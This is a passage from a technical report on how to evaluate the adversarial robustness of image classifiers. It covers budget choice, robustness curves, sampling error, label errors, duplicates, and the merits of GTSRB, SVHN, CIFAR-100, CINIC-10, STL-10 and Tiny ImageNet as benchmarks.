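The success rates before detection better support the broader warning about CIFAR-10. In an earlier paper, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021), AutoAttack at 0.5/255 fooled an undefended network on 12% of CIFAR-10 images and another on 97% of full-size ImageNet images. Image size isn't the main reason for the gap, since the attack already succeeded on 93% of ImageNet images at CIFAR-10's size of 32 × 32. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a more likely reason. Size clearly matters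 on CelebA-HQ, where the four classes stay the same and success at 0.5/255 rises from 11% to 28% and then 62% as the images get larger. The level of a CIFAR-10 score is therefore a poor guide to scores on larger images. The experiments included no defended models, so they can't show whether CIFAR-10 ranks defences in the right order.

### Setting a budget for a new dataset

Customary perturbation budgets suit the datasets they come from, and Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) point out in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that researchers rarely give reasons for them. A new dataset needs its own budget, between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is 0.5/255, half the gap between adjacent pixel values, because saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away any smaller change.

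The argument of Yang and colleagues implies that the allowed change should stay below D/2, where D is the smallest distance between two images from different classes. Risse and colleagues measured D in the ℓ∞ norm on 10,000 images from each of several datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes (D) | Ceiling (D/2) | Budgets in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.1, 0.3 |
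| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 2/255 to 8/255 |
| GTSRB | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) | 4/255, 8/255 |

MNIST's budget of 0.3 would be far too large for road signs, and even 8/255 is close to the limit, probably because dark photographs of different signs differ so little. The true limits may be lower, since a larger sample can contain closer pairs, as the full CIFAR-10 training set does. A single odd pair can also set the limit for a whole dataset, so the tester should inspect the closest pairs and remove duplicates and labelling errors.

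A budget below the ceiling can still be too large, as the invalid images on CIFAR-10 show. The tester therefore has to check that people still see the original label:

1. Attack a robust model at several budgets, since the changes that fool it are the likeliest to mislead people too.
2. Mix the attacked images with unaltered ones and show them, at a fixed display size, to people who don't know which are which and haven't seen the originals.
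3. Compare people's accuracy on the two groups, and keep the largest budget at which it is about the same.

The comparison must include unaltered images. If people misread 10% of the small originals, a 10% error rate on the attacked versions is no evidence that the attack made them harder to read. The tester should also repeat the check after changing the image size, because the same change to each pixel value may be more or less visible in a sharper image.

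### A curve over several budgets

Even a well-chosen budget measures robustness at only one size of change, and defences can rank differently at other sizes. Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks trained in five ways. The robust accuracies below are percentages converted from error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
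| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training on a provable bound | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Of the four defences, adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. The rankings of newer and larger networks might change less, but results for a single budget would still mislead whenever they do change. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, also found that rankings changed with the budget when they compared 16 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Yet when Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget.

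A robustness curve, proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), plots robust accuracy against ε. To draw one, the tester finds the smallest change that fools the model on each image. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε. Suppose a model misclassifies one of five images before any attack, and the other four need changes of 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255. The curve starts at 80%, the clean accuracy, and falls to 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255.

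Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. For attacks that need a fixed budget, such as PGD, Dong and colleagues use a binary search. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, they try 4/255, and so on. Running AutoAttack at four or five budgets in increasing order takes less compute. An image that is successfully attacked at one budget is also vulnerable at every larger one, so the tester only has to rerun the attack on the remaining images.

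The shape of the curve can show problems that are not visible in a single score. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models bend near the budget used in training, which may mean that training gave little protection beyond that budget. The curve can also show that an attack is faulty. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture grey, so robust accuracy on ten balanced classes should not exceed 10%. If measured accuracy there is well above that, the attack is too weak, and the scores at smaller budgets are probably too high as well.

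## Which images are tested, and how many

Robust accuracy and robustness curves describe only the images that the tester attacked. Testers usually attack all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, but most use only a sample of ImageNet to save time. The sample may contain too many easy images, or it may be so small that the result depends largely on chance.

### Images that resist attack

To show how much easy images can distort a test, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, went looking for the easiest they could find. They downloaded about 1,000 pictures for each ImageNet class from the photo site Flickr and filtered them in two steps:

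1. They kept a picture only if three undefended networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) all labelled it correctly. About a million pictures shrank to 434,337.
2. They attacked these with PGD at ε = 0.01, about 2.5/255, and kept the pictures that all three networks still got right. This left 15,554, or 3.6%.

The survivors are a lopsided collection. They cover only 604 of the 1,000 classes, and half of those have seven pictures or fewer.

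Pestana and colleagues propose three scores for a dataset. The first is the share of images whose predicted label an attack fails to change. The second is the smallest ε at which the attack changes the label on a chosen share of images, such as half. The third is the share of images that keep their predicted label under attack when a defence is in place. All three depend on the model and the attack, so a dataset has no single value for any of them.

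On 5,000 random ImageNet images, PGD at ε = 0.01 cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%. On 5,000 of the resistant images, ResNet-50 kept 99.8%, as expected, since it was used to help select them. Four networks that were not used in the selection give a fairer test. They scored between 41% and 58% on resistant images and 0% on ordinary ones, so the resistance depends partly on the images. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, also treat vulnerability as a property of the data. They found that networks became more robust when trained only on images whose loss is, on average, least sensitive to small changes.

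Texture partly explains which images resist attack. A simple classifier given only texture statistics from a greyscale version of each image distinguished resistant images from others with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Images were more likely to be resistant if their neighbouring pixels differed little.

### A ranking that reverses

Pestana and colleagues then tried two defences that process the image before an undefended network classifies it. BaRT applies a random series of transformations, such as blurring and compression. ResUpNet, their earlier design, uses a neural network to clean the image's brightness channel. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" images are those that lack the resistance.

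| Attack | Ordinary, no defence | Ordinary, BaRT | Ordinary, ResUpNet | Resistant, no defence | Resistant, BaRT | Resistant, ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 31.0 | 100 | 94.7 | 87.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 5.9 | 28.0 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 86.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0 | 4.1 | 14.0 | 43.9 | 57.2 | 83.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.04 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 17.5 | 34.9 | 79.2 |

Under FGSM at 0.01, ResUpNet beat BaRT on ordinary pictures but lost to it on resistant ones for all seven networks in the experiment. This is probably because FGSM never fools ResNet-50 on the resistant pictures even without a defence, so a defence can only lower accuracy there, and BaRT lowers it less. ResUpNet leads again once PGD is strong enough to fool the network. Under PGD at 0.01, BaRT led on resistant pictures for only two of the seven networks, and at larger budgets for none. On ordinary pictures,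 ResUpNet led for all seven at 0.01, but BaRT led for two networks at 0.02 and for three at 0.04. In those cases BaRT led by less than four points, and both defences scored 8% or less.

The figures for ordinary pictures are rough. The seven networks' clean accuracies on them are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that some results came from a single batch of 64 images. But a small sample can't explain a gap as large as the one between 4.5% and 31.0%. The attacks also seem to have targeted the network without its defence, so the real protection is probably weaker.

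This experiment did not test the defences on random ImageNet images. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020), compared them on a random set and on a set of unusually hard images. ResUpNet mostly did best on both at the smaller budgets. The paper also shows that accuracy varies much less from one random set to another than it does between random and hand-picked sets. Across five non-overlapping random sets of 5,000 images, ResNet-50's clean accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 77.0%, and its accuracy under FGSM at 0.01 ranged from 6.7% to 8.0%. On a hand-picked "Best" set, the figures were 96.9% and 18.4%. Under PGD, ResNet-50 scored about zero on every set.

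### How testers choose a sample

Many testers attack only the images that a model already classifies correctly. Pestana and colleagues repeat the argument for this, which is that an attack on a misclassified image succeeds by default and so makes the attack look stronger than it is. This is a good reason to exclude misclassified images when comparing attacks, but excluding them when comparing models favors those with low clean accuracy. Suppose model A has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, and model B has 70% and 56%. If each model is tested only on the images it classifies correctly, A scores 60/90 = 67% and B scores 56/70 = 80%, although A withstands the attack on more images.

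Using only images that every model classifies correctly avoids this problem, but the weakest model then strongly influences which images are tested. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept the ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, including AlexNet, an old and comparatively inaccurate network. This left only 19,025 images, or 38%, and they are easier than the rest.

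Taking the first 1,000 images is safe only if the files are in random order. Software often reads ImageNet's validation images one class folder at a time. Each class has 50 images, so the first 1,000 cover only 20 classes, all fish or birds. MNIST has a similar problem because the first half of its test set contains the cleaner, easier digits.

Taking the same number of images from each class keeps the classes in proportion. Wang tested on five ImageNet images per class, 5,000 in all. This also gives a slightly more precise overall score than sampling at random. If half the classes had a robust accuracy of 70% and the other half 30%, the margin of error would fall from ±1.4 points to ±1.3. Five images give almost no information about any one class, since a single image changes that class's score by 20 points.

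Dropping ambiguous images raises the score, because they are among the easiest to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues measured ambiguity as the network's second-highest probability divided by its highest. The closer this ratio was to 1, the smaller the change an attacker needed, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.66. Removing images that people misread under attack also raises the score, by about six points for the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. A tester who drops images should therefore report the score with and without them. The choice of which images to drop should rest on human judgement, because a filter based on one model's confidence favours that model.

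### How much luck is in a score

If a tester draws n images at random and the model withstands the attack on a share p of them, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

| Images | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Margin at 70% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | ±4.3 points | ±4.0 points |
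| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.9 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. It covers only random variation in which images are sampled, and a weak attack or a biased sample can cause much larger errors. A tester who attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images knows the exact score on those images for that attack. The ±1.0 is then the margin for using that score to estimate performance on new images of the same kind.

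Ozbulak and colleagues report what looks like a much bigger effect for transfer attacks, in which an attacker prepares an image on one network and uses it against another. They drew 1,000 of their 19,025 images at random and repeated this 10,000 times. The attack's success rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest draw and the highest.

Ordinary sampling error accounts for nearly all of that. At a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation for a sample of 1,000 images is 1.6 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws each lie almost four standard deviations from the average, which puts them about 12 points apart. Two draws picked at random would differ by less than 4.4 points 95% of the time. When the team removed the least and most ambiguous images, the largest difference fell to 7.6 points, but part of that drop may be because samples from a smaller pool overlap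 more.

Small samples are common where testing is slow. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong and colleagues used 1,000 random ImageNet images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposes a defence that cleans each picture with an image generator, and tests it on 512 CIFAR-10 images. It also reports eight published models' scores on both this sample and RobustBench's full test set. Seven scored higher on the sample, one of them by three points (59.18% against 56.17%), so these 512 images were slightly easier than average.

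### Two models on the same images

However, only one adjacent pair in the ranking of those eight models swapped places. An easy sample raises every model's score, so the difference between two models' scores is more reliable than either score, provided that both models are tested on the same images.

Suppose that, out of n images, b survive the attack only with model A and c survive only with model B. Images on which both succeed or both fail cancel out, and the difference in robust accuracy and its 95% margin are

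difference = (b − c)/n

margin = 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If model A scores 60% and model B scores 58% on separate random samples of 5,000 images each, the margin of error on the two-point gap is ±1.9 points, so A's lead barely exceeds it. If both models are tested on the same 5,000 images and only one of them is correct on 500 of those (A on b = 300, B on c = 200), the margin is ±0.9 points. If there are only 200 such images, it is ±0.6 points.

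Computing this margin requires each model's result on each image, but papers usually publish only the totals. RobustBench publishes its models and the list of its 5,000 ImageNet images, which makes the calculation possible. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used the same 5,000 images to test 85 ImageNet models. *AttackBench* (2024) describes its ImageNet images as a random 5,000 from the validation set. When two papers each draw their own 5,000, comparisons between their models lose most of the benefit of testing on the same images.

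A reader without image-by-image results can still calculate how often two models would have to disagree before chance alone might explain the gap between them. The table lists this rate for several gains in robust accuracy.

| Comparison | Images | Gain in points | Margin with separate samples | Gain exceeds its margin if the models disagree on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-10 models with the same network and amount of extra data, 67.31% and 67.73% | 10,000 | 0.42 | ±1.3 | 4.6% of images |
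| RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, 73.71% and 74.97% | 10,000 | 1.26 | ±1.2 | 41% |
| Wang's smallest gain on CIFAR-100, 42.7% to 43.1% | 10,000 | 0.4 | ±1.4 | 4.2% |
| Wang's smallest gain on ImageNet, 48.1% to 49.6% | 5,000 | 1.5 | ±2.0 | 29% |

The vision transformer's lead is probably not due to chance. The two models would disagree on only about 38% of images even if their failures were unrelated, and real models disagree less because some images are hard for all of them. Wang's ImageNet gain would fall within the margin of error if the two versions had been tested on separate samples, but Wang kept each original network and replaced only its final layer, so the two versions probably agree on well over 71% of images. The gains of about 0.4 points are too small to judge without image-by-image results.

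These formulas don't fit Wang's model well because they treat images as independent, while the model's answer for one image depends on the others in the batch. The formulas also leave out the randomness of training. The same method with different random starting weights gives a slightly different network, so a gain of half a point may disappear in a second training run.

### Wrong labels

A random sample of a dataset will include some of its labeling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set, about 6%. Correcting labels can change which model scores higher. For example, NASNet beats ResNet-18 on the original labels but loses to it on the corrected ones.

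That comparison concerns clean accuracy, but we can roughly estimate the effect on robust accuracy. If 6% of labels are wrong, a classifier that always names the true class scores 94%. A model that withstands attacks on 60% of images would lose at most 3.6 points. Most models would lose a similar amount, so wrong test labels probably affect the scores more than the ranking.

Sanyal and colleagues measured the effect of wrong training labels on robustness more directly. They deliberately mislabeled some MNIST training images and trained networks until they fitted every label. Error under attack rose with the share of wrong labels. In their theory, a few wrong labels can do widespread damage because each can make a whole cluster of similar images vulnerable. If images form 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels are wrong, a training set of about 76,000 images has a 95% chance of containing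 a wrong label in every cluster.

Adversarial training partly avoids this, because the resulting networks do not fit some of the mislabelled images. They also fail to fit some unusual images with correct labels, such as those of a rare kind of dog, which lowers their clean accuracy. Removing the wrong labels is not enough to make an ordinary network robust. Experiments with random labels may exaggerate the problem, since *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that naturally occurring label errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

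### Duplicates

If a test image also appears in the training set, a model can classify it correctly by memorizing it. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's. They replaced those test images with new ones to create ciFAIR, and report that accuracy dropped by 9% to 14% relative to the original performance. On CIFAR-10 this must refer to growth in the error rate, because replacing 3.3% of the images can't lower accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

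Barz and Denzler measured only clean accuracy, and duplicates could affect robust accuracy more. For example, the largest CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on training images and 43.2% on test images. If its robust accuracy on the duplicates were also 90.3%, it would be about 41.6% on the remaining test images, so the duplicates would have added 1.6 points. With CIFAR-100's share of duplicates, the same gap would add nearly five points. These estimates are high because many of the duplicates are not exact copies.

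Duplicates within the training set are a separate problem. Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, added copies of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. The copies did not considerably improve the accuracy of an ordinary network, and they reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained one. A tester can measure the effect of duplicates shared between the training and test sets, instead of relying on the estimates above, by running the same attack on CIFAR and ciFAIR.

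## Traffic signs and other small-image alternatives

A full AutoAttack run on CIFAR-10 can take half a day on one GPU, so researchers who want a second dataset often look for one of similar size. The usual candidates are GTSRB, SVHN, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Each differs from CIFAR-10 in several ways, so it is hard to tell why a defence scores higher or lower on it. Still, a defence that does well on two or three of them is less likely to be exploiting a quirk of a single dataset. GTSRB is the only one of the six with an obvious safety use, but its results are also the easiest to misinterpret.

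### The photographs in GTSRB

GTSRB contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign, taken from a moving car. Each picture shows one sign with a narrow border of background. Some signs are in full sun and others in deep shade, and some are blurred or partly hidden. The originals range from 15 to 250 pixels a side, largely because the car's distance from the signs varied, and most testers resize them to 32 × 32.

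Objects within a class vary much less in GTSRB than in CIFAR-10. Two cats can differ in colour, shape and pose, but two 50 km/h signs are practically identical, and their pictures differ because of the light, distance, angle and camera. GTSRB is therefore good for studying how those conditions affect robustness (dark photographs, for example, seem easier to attack), but poor for testing whether a defence can cope with varied objects.

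Road authorities also design signs to be easy to tell apart at a glance, which should help a classifier. Warnings and prohibitions differ in both shape and colour, so an attacker would have to disguise both. But eight of the 43 classes are speed limits that share a red ring and differ only in their digits. A classifier can have a high average score and still often confuse these eight, and those are some of the most dangerous mistakes it could make.

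The classes also vary greatly in size, from about 200 to more than 2,000 training images and from 60 to 750 test images. Robust accuracy over all images therefore depends mostly on the common signs. A tester can correct for this by computing robust accuracy for each class and averaging the 43 results.

### One training method on four datasets

The most useful comparison comes from Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each of four datasets at ε = 8/255 and tested each model with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack. The last column gives the average for the weakest 30% of classes, which is three classes in most of the datasets and about 13 in GTSRB. All figures are percentages.

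| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Weakest classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1 | 49.3 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| SVHN | 93.2 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| STL-10 | 67.1 | 36.3 | 32.6 | 10.1 |
| GTSRB | 88.1 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 27.0 |

GTSRB was the easiest of the four to defend, even though it has more than four times as many classes as the others. Undefended networks classify about 98% of its unaltered images correctly, but adversarial training lowers that to 88% and an attack lowers it to 58%. High clean accuracy is no reason to reject a robustness benchmark as long as the robust scores leave room for improvement, as GTSRB's do.

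These scores come from a small network trained without extra images, so they are far from the best possible. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 by seven methods, most of which reached 50% to 56% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Across three training runs from different random starting points, robust accuracy usually varied by well under one point, but in one setting the standard deviation was 7.8 points, so a single run can be misleading.

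The weakest classes in GTSRB score less than half the average. Some of them may be hard to classify, but the shortage of training images probably contributes. Sow and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by giving some CIFAR-10 classes a fifth as many training images as the others. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.2% to 39.6%, while accuracy on the weakest three classes under PGD fell from 28.4% to 6.3%. A similar change to SVHN lowered accuracy on its weakest classes from 47.2% to 33.7%. Part of each drop must come from having fewer training images in total, but the weakest classes lost far more than the average.

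### When the better defence depends on the dataset

The paper's own defence changes how much each training image counts. If ℓᵢ is the loss on image i under attack, the weight of that image is

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/r) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/r)

where r controls how strongly training concentrates on the images that the attack harms most. At r = 10, an image with a loss of 2 counts 1.1 times as much as an image with a loss of 1. At r = 1, it counts 2.7 times as much, and at r = 0.1, about 22,000 times. Training starts at 10 and ends at 0.1. The table shows how many percentage points one version of this method gained or lost compared with ordinary adversarial training.

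| Dataset | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +9.2 | −1.0 |
| SVHN | +7.9 | +2.9 |
| STL-10 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| GTSRB | +0.4 | −0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the method appeared to gain nine points under PGD but gained nothing under AutoAttack. On GTSRB, it made no real difference under either attack, while on SVHN and STL-10 it seems to have helped. Testing on a second dataset can therefore show that a defence is less general than it looked, but it can't make up for a weak attack.

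Using a strong attack matters most on SVHN. Two older reweighting methods, MAIL and GAIRAT, scored about seven points higher than ordinary adversarial training there under PGD, but five to seven points lower under AutoAttack. Even ordinary adversarial training scored 11.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD on SVHN, compared with 4.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on GTSRB.

Yang and colleagues found SVHN about 11 points easier to defend than CIFAR-10, but they used ten-step PGD. In the four-dataset comparison, under AutoAttack, the difference is only one point. SVHN also has more of some digits than others, so a classifier that always answered "1" would be right on 19.6% of its test images. When scores are rescaled so that the best constant answer gets 0, SVHN gets 0.33 and CIFAR-10 gets 0.39, so SVHN may be the harder dataset to defend.

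### GTSRB beside MNIST and CIFAR-10

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) tested networks for all three datasets with the same attacks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack*. Their new attack uses the fact that many networks are exactly linear within small regions of image space. Inside one region, the attack can calculate the smallest change, measured in ℓ2 norm, that alters the network's classification. It then moves to a nearby region and repeats the calculation, up to 500 times from each of several starting points. On 500 CIFAR-10 images it took 150 hours on one GPU, while DeepFool, the fastest attack they tried, took less than a minute.

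The table gives results for three networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Each figure is the lowest robust accuracy, in percent, that any of the attacks reached on the first 500 test images.

| ℓ2 budget | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 98.4 | 90.4 | 79.4 |
| 0.25 | not tested | 68.6 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | not tested | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| 1.0 | 73.6 | 19.4 | 22.6 |
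| 1.25 | not tested | 7.2 | 12.0 |

The GTSRB network starts 11 points ahead of the CIFAR-10 network and is slightly behind it from a budget of 0.5 onwards. With 500 images, a gap of four points could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the lead disappears. This may be because GTSRB includes many dim, low-contrast pictures that a small change can spoil, but the GTSRB network also had two convolutional layers, while the CIFAR-10 network had eight.

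The result was clearer for undefended networks, with the GTSRB network still classifying 31.6% of images correctly at an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 and the CIFAR-10 network only 9.2%. GTSRB is somewhat better for ranking undefended models, since fewer of them will score zero. The undefended GTSRB network of Vaishnavi and colleagues also kept its accuracy well above zero under PGD at 8/255.

The three datasets also differ in how much a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy. At a budget of 1.5, the MNIST network in the table kept 74.8% accuracy under PGD with 10,000 restarts, but only 25.8% under the new attack. Tramèr and Boneh's threshold filters would explain the gap. On GTSRB, PGD with the same number of restarts overestimated robust accuracy by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.2 on CIFAR-10 and 10.1 on MNIST. Together with the small gap between PGD and AutoAttack in the four-dataset comparison,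 this suggests that a many-step attack usually gives a close estimate of robust accuracy on GTSRB. AutoAttack is still worth running, because neither study tried a defence that obstructs gradients.

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, a third group, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), measured 91.6% robust accuracy on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10 after the same kind of adversarial training. Undefended networks scored 0% on both.

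One study used GTSRB to test a system that compares incoming images with the training images and rejects those that look unusual. The system caught images altered by PGD but missed many from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes. It also rejected photographs that had only been brightened a little and that the classifier would have labelled correctly. A car with such a detector might fail to read signs when the light changed, so this fault matters much more for road signs than for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

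### Thirty frames of every sign

GTSRB has fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Its images come from video, and the organisers kept 30 frames of each physical sign as the car approached. The 39,209 training images therefore show about 1,300 signs, and the 12,630 test images show 421. The smallest test classes, with 60 images each, contain two signs.

This makes scores less certain. With a robust accuracy of 57.8% on 12,630 independent images, the 95% margin of error would be ±0.9 points. If an attack always succeeded or failed on all 30 frames of a sign together, the test would be worth only 421 observations, and the margin would be

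1.96 × √(0.578 × 0.422 / 421) ≈ 0.047, or ±4.7 points

The true margin lies between the two, because frames taken far from a sign look quite different from frames taken close to it. Two defences tested on the same frames can be compared more precisely than this, but a one-point lead on GTSRB still means less than a one-point lead on CIFAR-10.

Repeated frames do more harm when they end up in both the training set and the test set. The official split keeps all frames of a sign together, but not everyone uses it. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes GTSRB as 31,367 training images and 7,842 test images. These add up to exactly 39,209, so the study appears to have divided the official training set and left the official test set out. If someone makes such a split at random, frame by frame, each test image has on average about 23 near-copies in the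 training set. The study's clean accuracy was 99.90%, higher than the 97% to 98% that other studies in this report obtained with undefended networks, though the choice of network could also account for that. (Its attacks alter the training images rather than the test images, so its other figures don't measure robust accuracy.)

Papers also differ in how they prepare the images. The study of pixel discretization removed dark photographs and reported 74.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while Vaishnavi and colleagues reported 55.3% with a similar attack and the same budget. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) resized the signs to 32 × 32, although the earlier work it builds on used 224 × 224. Its attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount, which is 1.2% of the pixels at the smaller size but would be 0.02% at the larger.

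A weak attack can produce bigger differences than any of these choices. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that a single FGSM step at ε = 0.03 lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an old and simple network, by 1.16% on GTSRB. At almost the same budget, ten-step PGD left Vaishnavi and colleagues' undefended network with 18.7% accuracy. AlexNet is unlikely to be that much more robust. GTSRB scores from different papers are comparable only if the split, the image size, the excluded images and the attack all match.

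### SVHN and the value of extra training images

SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, often with parts of the neighbouring digits at the edges. It has the same image size and number of classes as CIFAR-10, but its images show simple symbols in varied fonts, colours and lighting instead of varied objects. It has 73,257 standard training images and about 531,000 additional, easier ones.

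SVHN's main advantage is its additional images. With them, testers can measure how robust accuracy grows with the amount of data using real, labelled pictures, whereas CIFAR-10 would require synthetic ones. Schmidt and colleagues used SVHN this way to show that clean accuracy levels off long before robust accuracy does. The dataset is less suitable for predicting how a defence will perform on photographs of objects, because telling a 3 from an 8 depends on a few strokes.

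In the four-dataset comparison, the paper's own defence had the best robust accuracy on SVHN, 49.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. RobustBench has no SVHN table, so there is no agreed record to compare a new result with.

### CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and STL-10

CIFAR-100 is the easiest addition to a CIFAR-10 test. The images have the same size and style, the code needs almost no changes, and RobustBench ranks CIFAR-100 models at a perturbation size of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and many of its 100 classes are similar, such as maple and oak.

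Scores are much lower as a result. Wang's method reached only about 43% with one strong CIFAR-100 network under a custom attack. CIFAR-100 therefore leaves more room for improvement than CIFAR-10, but how much is unclear because the estimate that people would score about 90% applies only to CIFAR-10. A defence that improves scores on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 might need more images per class, or it might separate similar classes badly. Also scoring results by CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes helps distinguish between these explanations.

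Researchers still use CIFAR-100 for new kinds of tests. In the sparse-attack study, the best network kept 55.3% robust accuracy when the attacker could completely change any ten pixels. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to evaluate models trained on tiny synthetic summaries of a dataset. CIFAR-100 contains many duplicates, so it is worth checking how much they contribute to any result on it.

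CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. It combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The 270,000 images are split equally into training, validation and test sets, so each class has 9,000 training images.

CINIC-10 is most useful for checking whether a CIFAR-10 model is robust on pictures from another source. The labels, image size and perturbation budget stay the same, so a drop in robust accuracy has fewer possible explanations than it would on CIFAR-100 or STL-10. Clean accuracy will probably drop too, and the tester should report both. For this test, the tester must leave out the pictures that CINIC-10 takes from CIFAR-10, which can be identified by their file names, because the model may have trained on them. Neither RobustBench nor the studies compared here provide a standard robust accuracy for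 CINIC-10, so the tester has to run the competing models as well as the new one.

STL-10 has ten classes much like CIFAR-10's, but its images are 96 × 96 pixels. It provides only 500 labelled training images per class, plus 100,000 unlabelled ones. The ResNet-18 in the four-dataset comparison reached 32.6% accuracy on STL-10 under AutoAttack, and the best variant reached 34.6%. Larger images and scarcer labels could both explain why this is so far below CIFAR-10's 45.2%, so STL-10 results are weak evidence about the effect of image size unless the tester also shrinks the images to 32 × 32 and retrains.

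The dataset is suited to testing whether a defence can use unlabelled images when labelled ones are scarce. Its scenes are also less tidy than CIFAR-10's. The pictures that Sow and colleagues found hardest to defend include a deer with a car in the background and a car with little more than its tyres visible. An attacker needs only a small change to push a model towards the wrong label for such pictures, and in the deer picture the wrong label, "car", matches an object in the background.

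### Tiny ImageNet and the problem of small budgets

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, with 500 training images per class, each 64 × 64 pixels. It offers some of ImageNet's variety without the computing demands of full-size images. Many of its classes are hard to tell apart at this size, so clean accuracy is low, and low robust accuracy may be due more to unreadable images than to a weak defence.

Papers also use very different budgets for Tiny ImageNet. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses ε = 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST. Its main score is certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the classification. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the exact robust accuracy and AutoAttack's score is an upper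 bound, so the gap between them is the range in which the exact value could lie.

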